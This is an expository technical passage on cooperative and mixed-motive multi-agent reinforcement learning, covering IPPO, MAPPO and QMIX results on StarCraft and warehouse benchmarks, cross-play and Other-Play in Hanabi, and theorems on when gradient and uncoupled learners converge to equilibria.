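Many simulated tasks make coordination easier to learn. In a simulated battle or warehouse, several joint policies can score highly, and a partly coordinated team usually scores higher than an uncoordinated one. Neural-network learners trained with gradient methods often do well on these tasks, although they fail on Claus and Boutilier's small games.

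### Independent learners, central critics and factored values

Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a gradient method with two networks. The actor turns an agent's observations into action probabilities, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. After a batch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the action's advantage Â, and the actor shifts towards actions with positive advantages. To keep the shift small, PPO maximises the average of

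min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising that probability beyond 0.6 brings no further gain in this update.

In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent receives the team's reward, and its critic receives only that agent's observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic information about the whole state. Agents use the critic only during training, so MAPPO agents still act on their own observations afterwards.

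A central critic of this kind estimates the value of a state, not of a joint action. It makes the advantage estimates less noisy but leaves the average direction of the gradient roughly unchanged. In a game with only one state, it provides no extra information, so it can't help learners avoid a poor equilibrium.

Another approach builds a joint value function from one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and these choices together give the highest joint estimate. Li and colleagues explain that most methods of this type depend on that property.

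Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the two-convention game. VDN adds separate values for each player, which would require the payoffs for matching, 2 and 1, to have the same total as the two payoffs for mismatching, both 0. QMIX would require one of player 1's actions to be at least as good as the other whatever player 2 does. Both algorithms can only approximate the payoffs, and the approximation depends on the play they learn from. If each player chooses A one time in five, the best-fitting sum ranks A and B by their average payoffs, 0.4 and 0.8. An independent learner makes the same comparison and also favors B.

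### Independent PPO on the StarCraft maps

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and the team has to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that IPPO beat QMIX and an early version of MAPPO on three difficult maps. Many researchers had expected centralised training to do better on such tasks, because independent learners face teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

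A follow-up, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, tested a better-tuned MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 maps with six runs each. The table gives median win rates in percent on the three difficult maps.

| Map | IPPO (2020) | MAPPO (2020) | IPPO (2021) | MAPPO (2021) | QMIX (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 6 units against 24 | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
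| 6 units against 8 | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 8 units against 9 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

IPPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on 21 of the 23 maps. IPPO and MAPPO were within four percentage points of each other on every map except the one with the largest team, where 27 agents face 30 enemies. On that map, MAPPO won 93.8% of battles and IPPO won 69.5%.

MAPPO's zero on the corridor map in 2020 therefore probably reflects how that version was built rather than a general weakness of central critics. In the follow-up, the critic's input strongly affected performance. Joining all the agents' observations into one long list worked badly, especially with many agents, and the game's summary of the state leaves out details that matter to individual agents. Combining that summary with each agent's observation worked well.

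Schroeder de Witt and colleagues attributed IPPO's success largely to clipping. Without it, the agents did badly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They suggest that clipping prevents sudden policy changes that would disrupt the teammates' learning. A result from the follow-up is consistent with this explanation. MAPPO did worse when it reused each batch of experience too many times, which lets policies change more between batches.

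A median can be high even when some runs fail. On the map with 6 units against 8, IPPO's median was 84.4, but the standard deviation was 33.3. Since no run can exceed 100, at least one must have scored far below the median.

The follow-up also used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about one another's cards. The maximum score is 25. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89. With five, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. MAPPO's critic receives the agent's own cards as input during training, which seems to help more in larger teams.

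### Shared and separate weights

Most of these "independent" learners shared their network weights. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) classes IPPO as a form of centralised training when its agents share weights. In the 2021 experiments, giving each agent its own networks reduced MAPPO's win rate from 90.6% to 13.0% on a map with ten agents and from 88.3% to 11.4% on the map with 6 units against 8, but only from 100% to 99.1% on an easy map.

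In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison of nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without parameter sharing. They ran each combination five times. The tasks included SMAC battles, a warehouse where robots deliver shelves, a foraging game, and the climbing and penalty games. The table shows average returns at the best point in training.

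| Task | IPPO, shared | IPPO, separate | MAPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 10 agents | 11.4 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 10.0 |
| SMAC, 3 units against 5 | 19.4 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 4.6 |
| Small warehouse, 2 robots | 20.2 | 8.7 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 31.8 | 14.1 | 49.4 | 38.7 |
| Climbing game (optimum 275) | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty game, k = −25 (optimum 250) | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

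Sharing a network among agents raised average returns in every group of tasks except the matrix games. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to the shared network learning from more experience. The benefit was greatest where rewards were rare. The shared networks also received each agent's label, so the agents could still take different roles.

The teams with separate networks may have scored low because they reached poor equilibria or because they learned too slowly for the time allowed. Their returns alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

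Sharing weights can also hurt performance when agents have different jobs. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) studied a task that combines observers and drones. Independent PPO learned the task, but PPO with shared weights failed to.

The warehouse rows also show that a central critic helps more with four robots than with two. Each robot sees only the squares next to it, and robots can block one another in narrow passages. Two robots rarely get stuck, and IPPO with shared weights does nearly as well as MAPPO. Four robots get stuck more often, and MAPPO then delivers over 50% more shelves than IPPO.

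### Missing a known optimum

Papoudakis and colleagues had their agents play each matrix game 25 times per episode, so the best possible return in the climbing game, which has nine joint actions, is 25 × 11 = 275. After 2.5 million training steps, all five IPPO runs ended at 175, or 7 per round. The agents had settled at the equilibrium (b, b), as simple Q-learners often do. MAPPO also scored 175 in every run, as expected if its central critic receives no extra information.

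In the penalty game, IPPO found an optimum in every run when k was 0. With k at −25, every run with shared weights ended at 50, or 2 per round. Runs with separate weights averaged 90, which is what one run at 250 and four at 50 would give. With k at −50 or lower, every IPPO run ended at 50. This matches the earlier calculation that the mediocre action has the highest expected payoff against a random partner once k is below −8.

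COMA, an algorithm whose critic also takes the agents' actions as input, averaged 185 in the climbing game with shared weights and 195 with separate ones. Some of its runs must therefore have earned more than 7 per round. But COMA was not a general solution, since it was among the weakest algorithms on most of the other tasks.

The foraging game also has a known optimum, because a team that collects everything scores 1. Papoudakis and colleagues tested a version in which two agents had to lift every item together. IPPO scored 1.00 when the agents could see the whole grid. When they could see only two squares in each direction, IPPO scored 0.78 and MAPPO 0.85, but another independent method, IA2C, still scored 1.00. None of the algorithms learned the task when three or more agents all had to lift together. In that version, no agent receives a reward until the whole team happens to lift the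 same item at once.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own method, IPPO. It showed relative overgeneralization on a grid-based stag hunt with a penalty for hunting alone, although they saw no sign of this on SMAC.

One possible remedy is to let some agents see what others have just chosen. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) describes three agents in a line, where the team's payoff depends on how well each neighbouring pair matches. If all choose 0 they receive 2, and if all choose 1 they receive 1.2. Agents that choose separately can get stuck at 1.2, because no one gains by switching alone. But if agent 2 sees and copies agent 1's choice, and agent 3 sees and copies agent 2's, agent 1 can move the whole team to 0 by switching.

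The links between agents have to suit the task. If agent 2 observes agents 1 and 3 but neither of them observes anyone, then when agent 1 switches, agent 2 may switch too while agent 3 does not, so the team can still be stuck. Ding, Tang and Jing prove which links are sufficient when payoffs come from pairs of agents. Their method requires agents to learn one another's choices before acting, which is not possible in every task.

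### Why high scores are compatible with the theory

The theorems show that poor equilibria can exist and can attract learners that start near them. They don't imply that every task has such equilibria, or that learners usually start near them. Many joint policies win a StarCraft battle, and a badly timed move by one unit may reduce the team's health without losing the battle, whereas in the climbing game, a player who tries action a at the wrong moment turns a payoff of 7 into −30.

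Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest another reason. A battle lasts many steps, so the agents may be able to replace one hard simultaneous choice with a series of easier ones. A unit can move towards an enemy, see whether its teammates follow, and retreat if they don't. Two players in a matrix game have to choose without seeing each other's move.

The scores are also a poor measure of how close the teams came to the optimum. Papoudakis and colleagues had a best possible return to compare with only in the matrix games and the foraging game. Their summary charts put the worst result in each task at 0 and the best at 1, so a 1 means only that no other algorithm did better. MAPPO's 49.4 in the warehouse shows that IPPO's 31.8 is not optimal, but not how far either score is from the best that four robots could do.

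### What newer benchmarks test

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Abel and Storkey (2026) later examined how much coordination the popular tasks demand. They compared agents that remember past observations with agents that react only to the current one. Both types did equally well in more than half of the scenarios, although an agent with a partial view should, in principle, need memory. They also found that coordination often relied on brittle links between simultaneous actions.

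*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) measured how much an agent's current observation reveals about its action. On SMACv2, a revised version of the StarCraft tasks, the figure was about 22% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 69% in Hanabi. Agents can evidently do well in some battles even when their actions depend only loosely on their current observations.

According to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), many algorithms that led on the older StarCraft and simulated football benchmarks can do worse than standard algorithms on other fully cooperative tasks.

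Some tasks also let the agents avoid cooperating. A random layout generator may accept any layout that the team can solve, including those that one agent could clear alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) presents a generator that certifies tasks as requiring cooperation, and confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to choose a non-cooperative solution whenever one is available. A high score on an uncertified task may therefore come from agents working without cooperating.

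*Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluates how teams coordinate as well as the outcome, because similar scores can hide differences in how teams work. The evaluation includes tasks where agents have to divide up jobs, and the paper reports differences in coordination between policies with similar outcomes.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

All the scores so far come from self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Let J(π, π′) be the expected return when player 1 uses policy π and player 2 uses π′. For runs i and j of a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

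½[J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)],

where the superscripts mark which player's policy it is. When i and j are the same run, this is the self-play score.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how players that coordinate with their training partners can fail with new ones. Two players are paid only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, players from two separate runs earn only 0.11 on average when paired. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play trains them to avoid it.

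Other-Play changes training so that agents learn to pull the tenth lever. At the start of each episode, it randomly relabels each player's actions and observations in ways that leave the game unchanged. If an agent favours one of the other nine levers, its partner is equally likely to pull any of those nine, so the agent earns 1/9 on average. The relabelling never moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is different. Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best rule for separate designers to agree on if they know the game's symmetries but share no labels for its states and actions.

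In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each method, using four network designs with three runs of each. The base method was SAD, a strong Hanabi algorithm at the time. One variant also trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
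|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and close to the maximum of 25, yet plain SAD agents from different runs played very badly together because they had learned different conventions. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another run took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

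Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. In its worst-matched Hanabi agent, a hint about any colour meant "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours leaves that rule intact. The gap is even wider when three players come from three different runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 across runs. Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to read agreed meanings into their partners' earlier moves, left a much smaller gap.

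Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. High scores between runs of the same program are therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

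Agents' scores with partners from other training runs may indicate how well they will play with other programs that follow the same method. Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of Other-Play with IPPO, varying details such as the network type and how the weights were initialised. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners, and kept eight runs of each of the others. On the cooperative game Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. All the versions used Other-Play, so this doesn't show that its agents can play with agents trained by a different method.

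When options are symmetric, agents that have not trained together may also have no way to agree on one. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, Other-Play could do no better than a random pull, which yields 0.1 on average. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses such cases by training agents to follow their partner's attention, so that they can settle on a choice during play.

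Varied training helps too. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents for the cooking game Overcooked with many partners and many generated kitchens. These agents beat those from earlier methods in cross-play on five standard kitchens, even though the earlier agents had trained on each of those kitchens and the new ones had not. They also did better when paired with programs that imitate human players.

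Separate training doesn't always produce incompatible conventions. In the task with observers and drones, IPPO agents still performed well with a teammate that had trained separately using a different algorithm, possibly because the task largely determines what each role should do, so few choices depend on convention.

### What cross-play adds to team optimality

Team optimality is a property of a joint policy, so an agent's part in an optimal policy may do badly with a different partner. If one pair always pulls one lever worth 1 and a second pair always pulls another, both pairs are team-optimal, but they earn nothing if they swap partners. A designer who controls every agent can ignore this and aim for the highest self-play score. When several designers each supply one agent, they need a high cross-play score, and the best policy for that may fall short of the team optimum, as pulling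 the tenth lever does.

Conventions can also differ in quality. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies them from a table of returns for every pairing of trained agents. Compatible agents do well together, but some conventions yield much higher returns than others. In the two-convention game, if gradient learners start at uniformly random points, 7/9 of runs end at A and 2/9 at B, for an average self-play payoff of 1.78. Pairs of players from different runs average 2 × (7/9)² + 1 × (2/9)², or about 1.26. Self-play falls short of the optimum of 2 because some runs end at B, and cross-play falls further because some pairs are mismatched.

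Agents can also score high in cross-play without reaching the optimum. IPPO's five runs on the climbing game all settled on the same equilibrium, so agents from any two runs could swap partners and still earn 175, which is 100 less than the team optimum.

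## Proofs and experiments where the players' payoffs differ

Agents with different owners or separate scores usually have different payoffs. Learning can then go wrong in three ways. The players may never settle, they may settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available outcome, or they may face a game in which no outcome is best for everyone. All three problems can occur with just two players who have two actions each.

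### Learners that never settle

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, player 1 expects (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and player 2 expects the negative of that. The slopes are

2(2q − 1) for player 1 and −2(2p − 1) for player 2.

Both are zero only at p = q = 1/2, the one equilibrium. Gradient learners with very small steps circle this point at a constant distance. Each step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 16η², so the learners spiral outwards. If η is 0.1 and they start at p = 0.60 and q = 0.50, one step takes them to p = 0.60 and q = 0.46, and the next takes them to about p = 0.58 and q = 0.42. When they reach the edges of the square, they keep going round.

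Gradient learners with a common payoff can't cycle like this if their steps are small, but they can if they make large moves simultaneously. Suppose one player of the two-convention game is at A and the other at B, and both switch to their best reply at once. They then swap actions forever. Yongacoglu and colleagues prevent this with inertia, which means each player sometimes keeps its old action even when another would be better, so eventually only one of them switches. Inertia doesn't help in matching pennies, because that game has no deterministic equilibrium to reach.

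### Learners that settle on the worse outcome

In this stag hunt, each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p and q be the players' probabilities of hunting the stag. Player 1 expects 5q from the stag and 2 + 2q from the hare, so its slope is 3q − 2, and player 2's is 3p − 2. If we use the probabilities of hunting the hare instead, these become the slopes of the two-convention game, with the hare in place of A. The gradient paths are therefore the same, but most of them now lead to the worse outcome. Every start with p + q below 4/3, which is 7/9 of the square, ends with both players hunting hares. Averaged over all starts, each player gets 2.67, while both would get 5 if they hunted the stag together.

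The game's potential explains the result. It is 2 when both players hunt hares, 1 when both hunt the stag and 0 otherwise, the same values as the payoffs in the two-convention game. Gradient learners move in the direction that increases the potential, which is highest when both hunt hares, even though both would get higher payoffs from hunting the stag together.

Leonardos and colleagues show that in any game with a potential, a player's payoff is the potential plus a term that the player's own choices don't affect. Here that term is 4 if the partner hunts the stag and 0 if not. So hunting the stag adds 4 to the partner's payoff, but gradient learners ignore this because it doesn't change their own payoff. If the 4 were raised to 99, hunting the stag together would be worth 100 to each player, and 7/9 of starting points would still lead both players to hunt hare.

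Rules that reliably find a team's optimum can make the outcome worse when players' payoffs differ. Log-linear learning spends nearly all its time where the potential is highest, so at a temperature of 0.25 these hunters would hunt hares in 98% of rounds. The rule with content and discontent agents favors hunting the stag, because it maximizes the sum of the payoffs rather than the potential.

### When no outcome is best for everyone

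Suppose two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If both choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A. The slopes of their expected payoffs, each with respect to the player's own probability, are 3q − 1 and 3p − 2. The line p + q = 1 divides the square of possible starting points in half, so learners who start at random are equally likely to end with both choosing A or both choosing B.

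This game has no team optimum, so we can't measure how often the players reach it. The payoffs add up to 3 at either outcome, and the potential is also equal at the two, so neither measure favours one outcome over the other. If the players toss a coin that both can see and use it to choose between the outcomes, they earn 1.5 each on average. Players who randomise separately can't do this, and they earn only 2/3 each at the mixed equilibrium.

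### A shared favourite is not enough

One might hope that a team's guarantees carry over if all the players at least agree on the best outcome. Yongacoglu and colleagues call such a game a common-interest game, and give an example where that hope fails. The numbers are costs, so lower is better:

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 | Player 2 chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 10, 3 | 5, 7 | 20, 20 |
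| Player 1 chooses 2 | 5, 7 | 10, 3 | 20, 20 |
| Player 1 chooses 3 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |

Both players like (3, 3) best, but they never reach it if they start at (1, 1) and take turns choosing a best reply. Player 1 moves to action 2, which cuts its cost from 10 to 5. Player 2 follows, which cuts its cost from 7 to 3. Player 1 then goes back to action 1, player 2 does the same, and the cycle repeats. Neither tries action 3, since its cost is 20 unless the other player chooses it too.

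The same thing happens to gradient learners that start out playing the three actions about equally often. Against a partner who picks each action a third of the time, action 3 gives an average loss of 13.3. The other two actions give an average loss of about 11.7 for player 1 and exactly 10 for player 2. Both players therefore abandon action 3, which leaves a form of matching pennies where player 1 wants the action numbers to differ and player 2 wants them to match.

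When players in a team take turns making best replies, they can't cycle, because each reply improves the common payoff. The guarantee for the aspiration-based rule of Yongacoglu and colleagues doesn't depend on that property. It requires only an outcome that each agent strictly prefers to all others, so it also covers this game.

### Conflict hidden in the changes of state

When a game's state can change, players may be opponents over time even if they have no conflict within any single state. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states and two agents. In one state the first agent always gets 2 and the second gets nothing, and in the other state the rewards are reversed. The agents' actions don't affect these rewards, so each state alone is trivially a potential game. But the state stays the same if the two actions match and changes if they don't. The agent getting the reward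 in the current state wants to match and the other wants to differ, so over time they are playing matching pennies.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. This game has none, so it isn't a Markov potential game, and their convergence theorem for gradient learners doesn't apply to it.

Conversely, a conflict at one step can disappear once later rewards are counted. In another of their examples, two agents play a game of pure conflict, and at the next step each receives the reward the other just had, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both therefore earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

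In a third example the agents have similar preferences over states, but their choices determine how long the game stays in its first state, and this is enough to rule out an exact potential. When agents have different rewards, the game is sure to have an exact potential if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't influence which state comes next.

### What learners can't do without knowing one another's payoffs

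Researchers looked for decades for a natural learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed that no rule can do this if it is uncoupled, which is a very mild restriction. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Gradient learning, replicator dynamics and best replies are all uncoupled.

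One of their proofs uses three players in a ring, each of whom wants to differ from the next. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing heads when the next player chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when the next player chooses heads, and 0 for a match. If every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to choose heads half the time. A player randomises only if heads and tails give it the same expected payoff, which depends on how often the next player chooses heads. Player 1 comes after player 3 in the ring, so player 1's equilibrium probability of heads depends on player 3's payoffs and not on its own. If a₃ rises to 1.1, that probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.524, and the others stay at 0.5.

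An uncoupled rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1's probability unchanged in the changed game when the three probabilities are 0.524, 0.5 and 0.5. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also leave that probability unchanged at the same point in the original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same holds for any small deviation by any of the three players, so no player ever corrects their own deviation.

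This makes the equilibrium unstable. Small disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes at that point has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the three players' rates of self-correction, which is zero, so their real parts can't all be negative.

The theorem still allows some positive results. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a common signal, as with the coin above. Uncoupled rules can also stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, provided that they occasionally move away from it. And they can converge in special families of games, such as two-player games that are zero-sum or have a potential. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that knowing a game belongs to such a family gives a player information about the others' payoffs. In a common-payoff game, each player's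 own payoffs are also everyone else's, so players have this information in full and the restriction to uncoupled rules does not limit them.

The 2003 theorem concerns smooth rules without randomness or memory beyond the current strategies. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, finds that uncoupled learners who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a deterministic equilibrium whenever one exists. Simpler rules fail in some games with three or more players, but such games may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when the number of players is large compared with the number of actions, a simple rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

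### What no smooth rule can do

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that in some games, even when players know everyone's payoffs, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule has long-run behaviour that matches the set of Nash equilibria. Under any such rule, some players will cycle, stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

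Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided closed loop in a four-dimensional space of strategies. Roughly, a rule that drew every starting point onto the loop would have to shrink a solid block onto a ring without tearing it. This is impossible because the ring has a hole and the block doesn't, so there must be some starting points that the rule doesn't draw onto the loop.

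A loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences among the payoffs, so almost no games have one. Milionis and colleagues therefore add a result for approximate equilibria. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, there is a family of games with positive volume in which no such rule converges, in their sense, to the set of strategies where nobody can gain more than ε. They numerically find values of ε up to about 0.09.

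Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact theorem needs both the coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence, under which a rule must treat all the equilibria in one connected piece alike. If every start only has to end at some equilibrium, the trivial rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. But the players must first compute that equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing so.

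Biggar and colleagues suspect that this is the real obstacle. They conjecture that if players could compute each step of some always-convergent rule in polynomial time, they could also compute equilibria in polynomial time, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker statement about rules with a measure of progress, meaning a quantity that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If two complexity classes differ, as they most likely do, no rule for all games can have both easily computed steps and an easily computed measure of progress. Common-payoff games have both, because the shared payoff measures the progress of gradient learners.

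### Payoffs that are nearly the same

Few real teams have exactly equal payoffs, so it matters whether learners still converge when payoffs differ slightly. We can test this by adding matching-pennies payoffs to the two-convention game. Player 1 receives an extra c from player 2 when their choices match and gives player 2 c when they don't.

| Strength of conflict c | Deterministic equilibria | Where gradient flow ends | Potentialness |
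|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A, A) and (B, B) | A from 78% of starts, B from 22% | 1 |
| 0.25 | (A, A) and (B, B) | A from 78% of starts, B from 22% | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | (A, A) | A from every start | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | none | it keeps cycling | 0.35 |

A little conflict between the players' payoffs has almost no effect. A moderate amount helps because, as conflict increases, the worse equilibrium disappears before the better one, though this might not happen with other payoffs. Learning stops converging only when the level of conflict, c, exceeds 1.

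The last column gives potentialness, a measure from *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci and colleagues, 2025). It builds on a theorem of Candogan and others that splits players' gains from deviating alone into a part that comes from a potential and a cyclic part, called harmonic. Potentialness is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the two sizes. It is 1 for every common-payoff game and 0 for matching pennies.

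Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each of several sizes and ran a learning rule equivalent to natural gradients with softmax policies. The learners started by playing every action with equal probability and had 2,000 steps to reach an equilibrium. They rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 but did in most games above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as the number of players or actions grew, so a large game with unrelated payoffs is seldom close to a potential game.

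High potentialness suggests that the players will converge, but the outcome they reach can still be bad for them. The prisoner's dilemma has a potentialness of 1, and its learners reliably converge to mutual defection.

In an α-potential game, when one player changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff differs by at most α from the change in a function that is the same for all players. At a joint strategy that maximises this function, no player can gain more than α by deviating alone. If every player's payoff is within ε of a common payoff, α is at most 2ε.

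Plank and Zhang bound α for games in which players steer their own randomly drifting states. Suppose player i's penalty for its distance from player j is wᵢⱼ times the distance squared. Each player i has a sum of |wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ| over the other players j, and the asymmetry is the largest of these sums. Two vehicles with weights of 1 and 0.9 on the gap between them have an asymmetry of 0.1. If the weights are 1 and 0, so that only one vehicle follows the other, the asymmetry is 1. The bound on α is the asymmetry multiplied by a term that grows with how far the states can spread. In some large networks, the asymmetry approaches zero as players are added, for instance when influence fades quickly enough with distance.

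### Unequal speeds and unequal information

Players may also learn at different speeds. Doubling one player's step size has the same effect on gradient learning as doubling its payoffs, which turns a common-payoff game into a weighted potential game. Leonardos and colleagues note that their convergence result extends to these games, so the players still settle, but unequal speeds change where they settle.

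Suppose player 1 of the two-convention game learns four times as fast as player 2. The boundary between the basins moves from p + q = 2/3 to p + 2q = 1. The slow player's starting point now matters twice as much as the fast player's, because the fast player adapts to the slow one before the slow one has moved far. The share of starting points that lead to B rises from 22% to 25%, and it approaches a third as the difference in speed grows. In the stag hunt, the corresponding shift helps the players by raising the share that reaches the stag from 22% to 25%.

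Giving learners more information doesn't always help them converge. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, win or lose. Bichler and colleagues found that when bidders know one another's valuations, the auction has no deterministic equilibrium, its potentialness is very low, and the learners don't converge. When each bidder knows only its own valuation, a deterministic equilibrium can exist and gradient-based learners can find it.

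### Teams that face other teams

In many games, teammates share a goal but compete against other teams. Each team must coordinate internally while its opponents keep changing their play. A team-Nash equilibrium is a set of team strategies from which no team can gain by changing its joint play. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium. For example, (B, B) in the two-convention game, which has no opposing team, is a Nash equilibrium but not a team-Nash equilibrium, because the team could gain 1 by changing its joint play.

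Donmez and colleagues combine two older rules in team fictitious play. An agent treats opponents as in classical fictitious play, keeping a running average of each opposing team's joint actions and taking that average as the team's strategy. With teammates, it uses log-linear learning at a temperature τ, where members reconsider their actions either one at a time or independently.

The guarantee covers teams that interact in pairs and whose potentials add up to zero. The members of a team need a common potential, but not identical payoffs. If one member reconsiders at a time, the amounts the teams could still gain by changing their joint strategies total at most τ log|A| in the long run. This is the bound for a single team, except that |A| now counts the joint actions of all the teams together. For two teams of four agents with two actions each, and a τ of 0.1, it comes to about 0.55. The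 bound applies to the average of past play, so the teams may go on changing what they do from round to round, as players of matching pennies would.

In simulations with two teams of four, ordinary smoothed fictitious play and a standard no-regret rule never reached a team-Nash equilibrium, but team fictitious play came close to one. Teams whose members acted as a single player or in two coordinated pairs got there faster. Donmez and colleagues also simulated an airport where a security chief guards six gates against three intruders who decide separately. The intruders attacked almost as well as if one person had directed them.

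The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the simulations ran for up to a million rounds. The agents must also observe their teammates' last actions and the joint actions of every opposing team that affects them, and they must know their own payoff function. If a team's potential differs from its welfare, the agents will coordinate on actions that maximize the potential rather than welfare, as the stag hunters do.

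### Sharing rewards to restore a common goal

A designer who controls the agents' rewards can try to remove the conflict. Suppose each player in the stag hunt gives a fraction s of its payoff to the other and keeps the rest. Player 1's slope becomes 3q − 2 + 4s, so it prefers the stag whenever q is above (2 − 4s)/3. When the players share a quarter of their payoffs, this threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the proportion of starting points that lead to the hare falls from 7/9 to 2/9. When they share half, they have a common payoff and almost every starting point leads to the stag.

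Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, had agents learn how much of their losses to share. Each agent divides its own loss among all the agents according to weights that add up to 1, so the total loss never changes. At the start, each agent keeps 99% of its own loss. It trains on its mixed loss, which is the part it keeps plus the parts it receives from others, and changes its weights only when that loss is rising. The paper derives this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy in the small region the agents are about to move through. In the versions with neural networks, an agent tries a random change to its sharing weights for a while and moves them the opposite way if its return gets worse.

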